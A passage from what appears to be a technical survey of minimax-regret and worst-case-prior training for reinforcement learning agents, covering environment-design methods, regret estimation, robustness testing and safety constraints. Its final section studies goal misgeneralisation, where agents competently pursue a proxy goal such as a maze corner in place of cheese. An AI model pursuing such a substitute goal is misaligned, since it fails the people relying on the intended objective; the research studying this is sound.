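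The policy and the prior can also cycle instead of converging. When the traveller crosses too rarely, nature makes the sound bridge more likely. The traveller then crosses more often, nature makes the weak bridge more likely, and the cycle repeats. With simultaneous updates of the kind above, $p$ and $q$ spiral away from the solution until one reaches 0 or 1. On a training graph, this appears as swings in the prior followed by swings in the policy. In the bridge game, with small steps, the averages of $p$ and $q$ over a long run still come close to the solution. Averaging is harder with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. The designer would have to save earlier policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode.

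### Training environments from a generator or a buffer

Nobody can list every possible maze or driving scenario. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses training environments, called levels, based on the agent's performance. If the program maximises regret and reaches an equilibrium with the agent, the agent has a minimax-regret policy and the distribution of levels is a worst-case prior. In theory this is the same game as before, but in practice both the regret and the equilibrium are approximate.

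Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a generator that builds each level piece by piece, for example by placing walls and a goal in a maze. Prioritised level replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead creates levels at random, scores each by the agent's estimated regret, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for further training. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels. Domain randomisation corresponds to giving every level the same score.

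A buffer is easier to run than a generator that must be trained, but it can contain only levels that the random process has produced. If one maze in a million exposes a weakness, the program will need about a million draws to find that maze.

Theoretical results for these methods used to describe only what would follow if training reached an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove convergence for a modified game. Nature chooses weights on a finite list of levels and receives a bonus for spreading them out:

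$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\beta}\big\{L(\pi,\beta)+\tau H(\beta)\big\},\qquad H(\beta)=-\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu)\log\beta(\mu).$$

The entropy $H(\beta)$ equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\beta$ from the uniform prior, so the bonus is the same as the penalty in distributionally robust optimisation with a uniform nominal prior. The bonus gives nature a unique best reply, in which each level's weight is proportional to $e^{R(\pi,\mu)/\tau}$.

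The bonus also changes the solution. The traveller crosses the bridge with probability $0.7+0.085\tau$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\tau=1$, the worst-case regret is 2.35 instead of 2.1. Once $\tau$ exceeds about 3.5, the traveller always crosses, as under the 50/50 prior. Reducing $\tau$ brings the game closer to the original but increases the bound on training time.

Monette and colleagues prove that training comes close to a stationary policy at some step, provided that nature learns much faster than the agent and the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the last step of the run, and the stationary policy may be a poor one. Their practical version departs from the theory by replacing levels during training and, on some tasks, using a score other than regret. On one of their three benchmarks, this version clearly beat earlier methods only when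 it used such a score, so the theorem doesn't explain that result.

### Estimating regret without knowing the optimum

Calculating regret requires the best attainable reward in each environment, which is usually unknown. PAIRED trains a second agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' rewards. If both agents fail in an environment, the estimate is near zero, even if an expert could do well there.

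Replay methods commonly use one of two formulas based on the agent's own predictions. Let $V(h_t)$ be the reward that the agent predicts for the rest of the episode after history $h_t$, and $G_{\max}$ the highest total reward it has ever obtained on the level. The Maximum Monte Carlo score is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(G_{\max}-V(h_t)\big).$$

The other formula, positive value loss, measures how often and by how much results exceed predictions:

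$$\frac1T\sum_t\max\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\kappa)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(h_{k+1})-V(h_k).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the surprise in round $k$, and $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later surprises.

Both scores can underestimate or overestimate regret. A traveller who has only ever taken the detour at a sound bridge has a best result of 3 and correctly predicts 3, so both scores are 0 although the true regret is 7. If a bridge is known to hold half the time, and the traveller always crosses, which is optimal, the true regret is 0. The traveller correctly predicts 5 but has sometimes earned 10, so the Maximum Monte Carlo score is 5 and the positive value loss averages 2.5.

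Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these scores on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range sensor. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly over the agent's success rates from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with learnability, which they define as $p(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$. Learnability is highest at a success rate of 50% and zero for layouts that the agent always or never solves. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also selected layouts the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its rewards poorly because it sees only part of its surroundings. A designer can detect whether training is repeating solved tasks by checking if success rates on most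 of the selected levels are close to 100%.

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, uses $p(1-p)$ directly. With the default settings, it tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains for 50 updates on an equal mix of these and new random levels. It then repeats the process. The method did better than the regret-based ones in their experiments, but it has no minimax guarantee, even at equilibrium, because a level can have high regret and low learnability, or the reverse. On a solvable maze with a reward of 1, an agent that always fails has the highest possible regret and a learnability of 0. A level that amounts to a coin toss has the highest possible learnability, although there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues also found that true regret works well where they could calculate it, so the regret-based methods do worse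 because their estimates of regret are poor.

Recent work uses both learnability and regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability, citing this evidence. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses both scores for choosing traffic scenarios and repeats the warning that regret estimates are noisy when rewards are rare. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret but adds information about transitions to the estimate.

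Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also use regret. They report that existing estimates of it miss difficult levels, particularly when a small share of the possible settings demands a much more complex policy, and that the problem worsens as environments grow. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, and give the generator more frequent feedback so that it can more easily learn which of its many choices made a level difficult. The new estimate outperformed the existing ones in their tests, and combining it with the more frequent feedback worked best in large environments. This makes regret more usable at scale, but a worst-case guarantee would require a bound on the estimate's error, which a better estimate doesn't by itself provide.

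### Keeping the mixture

Even with exact regrets, training can end with a best response to the worst-case prior instead of the minimax mixture. The designer can detect this by fixing the final policy and searching again for the prior that maximises its regret. If that regret is well above the policy's Bayesian regret under the final prior from training, the policy is not the minimax mixture. For a traveller who always crosses, for example, regret rises from 2.1 to 3.

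Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by keeping a list of strategies for each side. The program solves the matrix game between the two lists, trains a new policy against nature's current mixture, adds new strategies to both lists, and repeats. In the bridge example, suppose the lists contain only crossing and the sound bridge. Nature's best reply to crossing is the weak bridge, and the traveller's best reply to the weak bridge is the detour. With these added, the matrix game has all the strategies needed to give the solution of 0.7.

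The agent then draws one policy from the final mixture at the start of each episode. The drawback is that every addition requires a full round of training, and the program must estimate the payoff of every pair of strategies on the two lists. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, used this method to compare several objectives because they wanted a nearly optimal solution for each.

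### When the maximum regret can't fall

As the locked gate with 1,000 codes showed, one hopeless environment can determine the minimax regret. It can also stop training, since the traveller never practises at bridges if nature always picks the gate. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

A game with 64 levers demonstrates this stagnation. Pulling the one correct lever earns 1, and pulling any other loses 1. Nature can hide which lever is correct, but doing so makes the rewards and losses ten times larger. Guessing at random has an expected regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while no mistake has a regret above 2 when it is visible. Ordinary regret-based training therefore used almost only games with hidden answers. The resulting agent played as well as possible in those games but failed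 when the answer was visible. Its policy was still minimax, because the definition concerns only the highest regret. In training, stagnation appears as regret that plateaus above zero while one kind of level fills the buffer.

Their remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of games:

1. Solve the ordinary game and note which environments nature uses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every history that can occur in those environments.
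3. Let nature choose only from the other environments, and minimise the worst-case regret there by changing the policy's behaviour after other histories.
4. Repeat until nature has used every environment.

The traveller would first learn to guess randomly at the gate, then to cross bridges with probability 0.7. Each round leaves the regret in earlier environments unchanged and can't increase the worst-case regret over the rest, so the final policy is still minimax.

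Minimising regret afresh after every observation can bring back the inconsistency that made the traveller in the fog abandon a good plan. Beukman and colleagues give an example in which an agent receives a signal that is right 99% of the time, then bets 100 on which of two environments it is in. If it follows the signal, its regret is 2 in either environment. If it reconsiders after the signal and treats both environments as possible without considering how likely each is, it tosses a coin, and its regret is 100. Their refinement avoids this by changing behaviour only after histories that couldn't have occurred in the earlier games.

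The algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates these steps with a sequence of replay buffers. It starts a new buffer after a fixed amount of training and rejects levels that the agent can't distinguish from those in earlier buffers. A single network keeps learning, but only from the parts of an episode that look different from earlier levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi matched ordinary training when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible.

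The method requires knowing which histories can occur in which levels, which is rarely possible outside simple simulations. Its guarantees also assume that each game reaches equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to produce stagnation. They say stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many existing benchmarks, partly because poor regret estimates keep training from concentrating on levels where regret can't be reduced. More accurate estimates, such as those Mead and colleagues seek, could therefore make stagnation more common.

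### Environments that no policy can solve

When the payoff is utility, nature can stop learning even more simply, by choosing environments like the flood, where nothing helps. Lanier and colleagues describe an agent that searches a small platform surrounded by lava for a hidden goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, for up to 20 steps, and entering the lava ends the episode with a reward of −15. If nature may put the goal in the lava, the agent learns to jump in immediately, because a full search that fails gives −20. During training, the agent's reward stays at the level it would get by giving up.

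In FARR, an environment is feasible if some policy can earn at least a chosen threshold reward there. Nature receives a large penalty for choosing any other environment, so it looks for the hardest feasible ones. With a suitable threshold, the agent learns to search the platform. When nature maximised regret instead, it also chose mostly reachable goals, but the resulting policy had a lower worst-case reward on those goals than FARR's.

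The threshold determines which dangers the policy prepares for. In the bridge example, a threshold of 1 removes the flood, and the traveller still takes the detour. A threshold of 5 also removes the weak bridge, where even an informed traveller earns only 3, so the traveller crosses without protection. Neither threshold removes the locked gate, because a traveller who knows the code can earn 50 there.

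The program tests feasibility by training a separate agent on each candidate environment. If that agent fails because it had too little training, the program may exclude a difficult but solvable environment, which is the kind most important for a worst-case method to include. FARR also finds candidates by random search, so it can miss rare ones. Lanier and colleagues leave a more efficient search to future work.

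## Testing whether the policy is more robust

Training against a worst-case prior gives a guarantee only if the program found the solution, and the methods for large problems can't confirm that it did. Even with an exact solution, the guarantee covers only the environments in the model class, so the designer has to test the finished policy. The test also needs a comparison, since a policy can have a poor worst case because the problem is hard.

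### How to set up the test

Training has to stop before the test begins. Otherwise the test measures how quickly further training can repair the policy. A history-dependent policy may still use what it observes during an episode, but its parameters must stay fixed. If the solution is a mixture of several policies, the mixture must stay fixed too.

The natural comparison is with a policy trained on a uniform prior, using the same environments, kind of network and number of training steps. Outperforming a weaker baseline is little evidence of robustness; for example, the infra-Bayesian agent did better than Bayesian agents with badly wrong priors, but this doesn't show that it would beat one with a uniform prior.

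Average and worst-case performance need separate scores because they can rank the policies differently. At the bridge without inspection, the traveller trained on a 50/50 prior always crosses. This gives an average regret of 1.5 under that prior and a worst-case regret of 3. The minimax traveller has a regret of 2.1 on both measures.

Each policy also needs its own search for the environment where it does worst. A fixed policy's regret under any prior is an average of its regrets in single environments, so listing those regrets is more informative than reporting results for a few chosen priors. Random samples can miss rare failures. If a policy fails in 1% of environments, a test on 50 random environments will miss every failure about 60% of the time, and the test would need 299 environments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

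Noise in the regret estimates causes the opposite error, making the worst case look worse than it is. If 100 environments all have the same true regret and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average. Re-estimating the regret of the apparent worst case from fresh episodes removes this bias.

Finally, the test should include environments the policy wasn't trained on. New environments from the same generator show whether the policy depends on details of the training set. Environments from another source also test whether the designer's model class was broad enough.

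### The worst prior for a two-armed bandit

Kleine Buening and colleagues began their 2023 experiments with two-armed bandits that give rewards of 0 or 1. The Gittins index is an efficient way to find the Bayes-optimal policy when rewards are discounted. They fixed a beta prior for the first arm, varied the prior for the second, and calculated the Bayesian regret of the best response to each pair. Regret was high when the arms had similar expected rewards, and it seemed to be highest when their priors were identical. Less informative priors, which have lower parameters, generally increased it too.

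The regret can't keep increasing as the parameters approach 0. In that limit, each arm either always gives a reward or never does, so a single pull reveals which kind it is, and the regret falls to 0.25. With uniform priors and a discount factor of 0.9, the regret from the first three rounds alone is more than 0.3. This fits the worst-case prior of about Beta(0.8, 0.8) mentioned earlier.

This experiment describes only the worst-case prior among independent beta priors. It doesn't test whether one fixed policy is more robust than another, because the agent switches to a new best response whenever the prior changes.

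### Small sets of environments

The second experiment used five-round episodes in environments with random transition probabilities and a reward of 1 for taking one particular action in the last state. With two environments, a graph of the regret had the same shape as in the bridge game.

The graph also included posterior sampling, in which the traveller acts on one environment drawn from the prior. If the bridge is sound with probability $p$, the traveller crosses with probability $p$ and has a Bayesian regret of $10p(1-p)$. At $p=0.3$, crossing and the detour are equally good, so this regret equals the minimax value of 2.1. At $p=0.5$ it is 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the best response.

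Kleine Buening and colleagues then generated five sets of 16 environments. For each set, they compared the minimax policy with the best response to a uniform prior, and report that the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret. The direction of this result was certain in advance, because the minimax policy by definition has the lowest worst-case regret on its own model class. The experiment shows that the program can find a good approximation and that the advantage can be large. It doesn't show how either policy would perform in an environment outside the set.

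Jorge, one of the co-authors, compared minimax and uniform-trained policies under priors between the uniform and the worst-case one. The minimax policy had lower regret except under the priors closest to uniform. Theory determines which policy does better at each end, since no policy can beat the minimax policy under the worst-case prior or the uniform-trained policy under the uniform prior. Each fixed policy's regret changes linearly along a straight blend of two priors, so the two lines can cross at most once. The experiment showed that they cross near the uniform end, so a fairly small change in the prior was enough to remove the uniform-trained policy's advantage.

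Other problems can give the opposite result. The traveller who always crosses has a regret of $3(1-p)$, which is below the minimax traveller's 2.1 whenever $p$ is above 0.3. The minimax traveller therefore does no better at any prior between the worst case, $p=0.3$, and the uniform prior, $p=0.5$. The benefit appears only when fewer than 30% of bridges are sound, so a test restricted to priors between the two would miss it.

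### Five states and a thousand rounds

The third experiment had an infinite model class, with five states, two actions and a horizon of 1,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues could not compute exact solutions, so they used gradient descent-ascent with Dirichlet priors. They compared the resulting policy with approximate best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst-case prior.

They tested all three policies on six priors. Four were the uniform prior, the worst-case prior and two priors between them. The fifth was roughly uniform over deterministic environments, and the sixth put all its weight on Chain, a standard test problem. They judged the minimax policy the most robust across all six, but noted that an approximate solution is not guaranteed to be robust to every change in the prior.

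This is stronger evidence than the small sets provide, since the result wasn't certain in advance. But the Dirichlet family includes priors close to all six. With very small parameters, it produces almost deterministic transitions, and with very large ones it can concentrate on almost any single environment. An exact minimax solution for this family would therefore cover the test priors, so the experiment mainly checks how good the approximation is. It doesn't test the policy outside its model class. Six chosen priors also give only a lower bound on each policy's worst-case regret, because a search might find a worse prior.

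### Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Villin and colleagues tested the method on a second population of partners, which they held out of training. After training, they fixed the policy and reported its average utility, worst-case utility and worst-case regret with these partners. This procedure is closer to a sound test than the one in the 2023 paper, but the two studies aren't independent, since two of the three researchers worked on both.

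Their smaller problem is a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random, and "tit-for-tat" players, which copy the other player's last move. The agent also played against a copy of itself. For the test, Villin and colleagues generated 512 partners that behaved similarly to the original nine.

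| Partners | Measure | Maximin utility | Minimax regret | Uniform training | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Average utility | 7.69 | 8.23 | 8.54 | 7.40 |
| Training | Worst-case utility | 3.00 | 2.26 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Training | Worst-case regret | 9.00 | 3.79 | 4.97 | 5.50 |
| Held-out | Average utility | 8.34 | 7.96 | 8.07 | 7.47 |
| Held-out | Worst-case utility | 3.00 | 2.78 | 2.48 | 2.18 |
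| Held-out | Worst-case regret | 9.00 | 4.35 | 5.63 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, each method did best on the measure it optimised, which suggests that the program solved all three problems well. With the held-out partners, the two worst-case methods still did best on their own measures, but maximin utility, rather than uniform training, had the highest average.

The held-out partners were easier in one respect. The minimax-regret and uniform policies both had a higher worst-case utility with them than with the training partners, because a partner that is close to always defecting sometimes cooperates. With held-out partners, random play had a lower worst-case regret than the policy from uniform training.

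### What the maximin agent never learned

Against a partner who always defects, no policy can earn more than 3. If the payoff is utility, nature therefore keeps choosing this partner, and the agent doesn't train with cooperative ones. Villin and colleagues found that the resulting policy defects against defectors but hasn't learned how to respond when a partner cooperates. The worst-case score can't reveal this failure, because 3 is the best possible worst case.

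They suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case utility but a lower worst-case regret, which isn't possible with these partners. To guarantee 3, the agent has to defect in every round for as long as its partner does. Two copies of any such agent will therefore defect throughout and earn 3 each, whereas two cooperating copies would earn 12 each, so every policy with this guarantee has a regret of 9. Learning to respond to cooperative partners could still raise the average utility.

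Training on regret can leave a similar gap when regret stagnates. The refinement by Beukman and colleagues changes behaviour only after histories that can't occur in the worst-case environments. It would also suit the dilemma, because a partner that has cooperated can't be the constant defector, so the agent can learn a better response without lowering its guarantee of 3.

### Why maximin utility also won on regret

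In Villin and colleagues' larger problem, two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many bowls of soup as possible. Each cook sees only part of the room, and each delivery earns both of them a reward of 20. The researchers trained ten partners with different attitudes to risk and to the other cook's reward. They trained ten more the same way, with a different random seed, and kept these hidden. A third set of partners came from Melting Pot, a public benchmark.

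| Partners | Measure | Maximin utility | Minimax regret | Uniform training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Average utility | 267 | 232 | 210 |
| Training | Worst-case utility | 225 | 144 | 97 |
| Training | Worst-case regret | 266 | 231 | 358 |
| Held-out | Average utility | 196 | 172 | 151 |
| Held-out | Worst-case utility | 66 | 65 | 34 |
| Held-out | Worst-case regret | 266 | 248 | 327 |
| Benchmark | Average utility | 274 | 207 | 172 |
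| Benchmark | Worst-case utility | 225 | 149 | 106 |
| Benchmark | Worst-case regret | 118 | 187 | 228 |

Both worst-case methods beat uniform training on every measure. Maximin utility's lead over uniform training in worst-case utility fell from 128 points with the training partners to 32 with the held-out ones, but its held-out score was still almost twice as high. Minimax regret's lead in held-out worst-case utility is uncertain, because its score has a standard error of 16. The scores come from three training runs with the same partners, so the standard errors don't show how much the results would change with different partners.

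Uniform training maximises average utility over the training partners, so its exact solution would average at least as much as any other policy. It averaged 210, while training for maximin utility averaged 267, so uniform training fell at least 57 points short of its optimum. Part of the apparent gain in robustness must therefore come from faster learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture of partners acts as a curriculum, and they report that uniform training made almost no progress with at least one partner in one of the two kitchens. Running both methods until their scores stopped rising would help to separate the effect of the objective from that of learning speed.

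It is also surprising that maximin utility had a lower worst-case regret than minimax regret with the benchmark partners, 118 against 187. The difference is several times its standard error, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. The result doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory's guarantee covers only the training partners, and with them minimax regret did have the lower worst-case regret.

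Villin and colleagues think that their estimates of regret may have been too rough. The program estimated the best attainable utility with each partner by training a separate agent for 10 million steps. If that agent learns poorly with a difficult partner, nature chooses that partner too rarely. The estimates for ten partners and a copy of the agent also take 110 million steps, nearly three times the 40 million used to train the main policy. Maximin utility needs no such estimate. The policy trained with it had a higher average with all three groups of partners, which suggests that it simply learned to cook better.

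The cooking experiment also partly avoided the problem from the dilemma. During worst-case training, the program picked a random partner 5% of the time to keep its utility estimates current, so the agent kept meeting partners that nature would not otherwise have chosen.

The choice of partners mattered as well as their weights. Earlier benchmark agents, which trained for 25 times as many steps but without these partners, averaged at most 102 in the benchmark scenarios, well below the 172 from uniform training. The settings weren't identical, but the difference suggests that much of the improvement came from having a varied set of partners.

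### What closeness to the training set guarantees

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the training set, provided that each new line-up is close to one from training. They measure the distance between two line-ups by adding up the differences in the partners' action probabilities, in the state where this sum is largest. If a new line-up $\sigma$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a training line-up $\sigma'$, then for any policy

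$$|U(\pi,\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma')|<\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,T^2\,r_{\max},$$

where $T$ is the horizon and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in a round, ignoring its sign. A maximin policy's worst-case utility can therefore fall by at most this amount. For regret, the allowance is twice as large, because the best attainable utility can change too.

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a small difference in behaviour changes the reward in the current round by up to $\varepsilon r_{\max}$ and can also lead to a different state, which affects every later round. With $n$ rounds left, the two effects together are at most $n\varepsilon r_{\max}$. Summing over all $T$ rounds gives $\tfrac12T(T+1)\varepsilon r_{\max}$. This is slightly more than the published bound, whose proof miscounts the last round, but both grow as $T^2$.

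In the dilemma, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the horizon is 3 and the largest reward is 5, so the published allowance is 11.25. Subtracting it from the maximin policy's worst-case utility of 3 gives a guarantee of −8.25, which rules nothing out because scores in this game can't fall below 0. The guarantee would be informative only if $\varepsilon$ were below 0.13. The measured worst-case utility with the held-out partners was still 3, much better than the bound.

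The requirement is stricter for longer problems. The allowance is $\varepsilon T/2$ as a fraction of the largest possible total reward, so at a horizon of $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.002 for the allowance to be smaller than that total.

Losses can actually grow this fast when mistakes are permanent. Suppose a traveller earns 1 for each day that a bridge stands. The training bridge never collapses, but the real one has a 0.1% chance each day of collapsing for good. The expected loss is about 5 over 100 days and about 19 over 200. If workers rebuilt the bridge every night, the loss would be only 0.1 over 100 days and 0.2 over 200. The bound is therefore most pessimistic when the agent can recover.

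Closeness doesn't guarantee that average utility will be higher than the worst case because, as Villin and colleagues point out, all the new partners could resemble the worst one from training. The designer also has to know $\varepsilon$, which is difficult when the partners are people or programs that nobody has observed yet.

### Tests by other researchers

Villin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jack Li, Zeyu Dong and Shuo Han as confirming the 2023 results. In that study, nature chooses from an ambiguity set around a subjective prior, so it tests the restricted game.

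The more recent *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a worst-case prior. It trains an agent on grid problems that differ in both rewards and transition probabilities, then tests the agent on combinations it hasn't seen. The agent's value estimates have separate weights for the rewards and the transitions, so it can combine what it learned about each. It reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 91.3% when only the transitions varied in training, 86.8% when only the rewards did, and 86.7% for an earlier method.

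These results support varying the transitions during training, which accounted for most of the improvement. Nikulski and colleagues also prove a performance bound that weakens as the new transitions differ more from the training ones, much like the bound for unfamiliar partners. But they aim for good expected performance because they consider worst-case analysis too pessimistic. The accuracies are also averages, so 93.6% could mean small errors in every combination, or complete failure in about 6% of combinations and perfect behaviour in the rest.

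## Judging what the guarantee means for safety

Suppose a program has solved a regret game with value $v$, apart from an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Its policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$U(\pi,\mu)\ge U^*(\mu)-v-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every environment }\mu\text{ in the model class}.$$

If the payoff is utility, the guarantee is $U(\pi,\mu)\ge v-\varepsilon$ instead. Either way, it concerns the expected result, measured by the designer's reward function in environments the designer listed, and it assumes the environment is fixed before the episode starts. An unsafe policy can satisfy it because the average may be acceptable despite rare disasters, the reward may leave out something people care about, the real environment may be missing from the list, or an attacker may change the environment during the episode.

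### Disasters that low regret allows

In the bridge game without inspection, the minimax-regret policy crosses a weak bridge with probability 0.7. This depends on scoring a collapse as 0, only 3 less than the detour. If a collapse could kill the traveller, −100 might be a better score. The regret of crossing a weak bridge is then 103, and balancing the two regrets gives

$$7(1-q)=103q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac{7}{110}\approx0.064,\qquad\text{regret}\approx6.55.$$

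The traveller now crosses much less often, but if 1,000 travellers follow this policy at weak bridges, about 64 fall. If a collapse is scored as $-D$, the traveller crosses with probability $7/(10+D)$, which is below one in a thousand only when $D$ exceeds 6,990. The risk also depends on the reward for crossing a sound bridge. If that reward rises from 10 to 73, the traveller crosses about 40% of the time, even though a weak bridge is as deadly as before. Regret measures missed rewards and disasters on the same scale, so a large enough reward can justify risking any disaster with a finite score.

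Switching the payoff to utility would keep the traveller off the bridge, but it would also bring back the flood problem. Inspecting the bridge, where that is possible, avoids both problems because the traveller then never crosses a weak one.

Another option is to limit the probability of disaster separately from the payoff. If the traveller may cross a weak bridge at most 1% of the time, the worst-case regret rises from 6.55 to 6.93. Ruling out the risk entirely raises it to 7. A designer who looked only at the minimax solution would not discover that complete safety adds only 0.45 to the worst-case regret in this example.

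### Safety limits under an adversary

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study a safety limit that has to hold against an adversary who acts at every step. Their example is a car merging into traffic, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it. If $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_u$ an expected safety score and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's policy, the problem is

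$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{\bar\pi}J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\ge b.$$

The usual way to handle a constraint is to add $\lambda$ times the safety score to the reward and solve a single game. This can fail because the adversary that most reduces the reward may not be the one that most reduces safety. Suppose the required safety score is 0.5, and the other drivers can either hold the car up, which gives a reward of 2 and a safety score of 1, or cut in, which gives a reward of 8 and a safety score of 0. With $\lambda=5$, the combined score is 7 if they hold the car up and 8 if they cut in. An adversary that minimises the combined score will hold the car up, so the policy will look safe even though it violates the constraint when the other drivers cut in.

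Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a penalty only when the safety score is too low:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\big\{J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\max(b-J_u(\pi,\bar\pi),\,0)\big\}.$$

With $\lambda=20$, the score is −2 if the adversary cuts in and 2 if it holds the car up, so it cuts in and exposes the danger. A policy that is safe whatever the drivers do incurs no penalty, so its score is its true worst-case reward.

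Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm learns the system's dynamics while controlling it. They prove that its average regret and average violation per episode tend to zero, and safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones in the average violation. The total violation may still grow without limit. If it grew as the square root of the number of episodes, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The safety score is also an expectation, so a single episode can go badly without counting as a violation. The bound grows exponentially with episode length and assumes that the learned model's error estimates are reliable. They leave zero violation to future work.

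The algorithm stayed within the cost limit in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright. An earlier version without the constraint exceeded the limit on the cart task from about the 1,000th episode onwards. On the pendulum task, it exceeded the limit throughout the evaluation but earned more reward. Because that version ignores the limit, the comparison shows that the penalty has an effect, but not how the method compares with other constrained methods.

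In Ganguly and colleagues' formulation, the adversary's possible actions determine which transitions can occur in each state, and those transitions form a state-wise ambiguity set. Their argument that an ambiguity set can't represent drivers who react to the car therefore holds for a fixed ball around a nominal model, but not for ambiguity sets in general. The more important difference is the separate limit on safety.

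### When the agent learns the wrong goal

A policy can do well in training by pursuing a goal that happens to coincide with the intended one there. If the two goals call for different behaviour after training, the policy may competently pursue the wrong one, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training against worst-case environments prevents this.

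In the paper's main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese is usually in the top left corner. When it is there, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, called distinguishing levels, reward the agent more for pursuing the intended goal, the cheese, than for going to the corner.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of mazes. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes are distinguishing, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can meet this stopping condition, because it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If a fraction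 $\beta$ of the mazes it meets after training are distinguishing, and it loses more than $C$ in each, its average loss there is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, a policy within 0.01 of the best average return in training could lose over 90% of the attainable return in use. The theorem shows that such a policy can meet the stopping condition, but does not show that training will produce one.

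The second theorem concerns minimax regret. The agent sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and the minimax regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax solution therefore has regret at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze and under any distribution of mazes. If the adversary's choice of mazes is only within $\delta$ of the worst, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\delta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax solution.

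The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see which environment it is in. The bound then includes an extra term, the minimax regret minus the lowest regret any policy can achieve under the distribution the agent faces after training. For example, if every bridge turns out to be sound, always crossing has no regret, but the original minimax traveller still takes the detour 30% of the time and loses the full 2.1. The locked gate would make the extra term far larger. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the refinement by Beukman and colleagues as a remedy.

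### The maze experiments

They tested the idea on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes, each with an intended goal and an easy substitute:

| Task | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
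| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the last task, most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is useful. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They compared domain randomisation with prioritised level replay and ACCEL, the two regret-based methods that keep difficult levels in a buffer. For the best attainable return in a maze, each regret-based method used either the highest return seen there so far or the exact figure from a graph algorithm. Every policy trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests. The final test used 256 distinguishing mazes.

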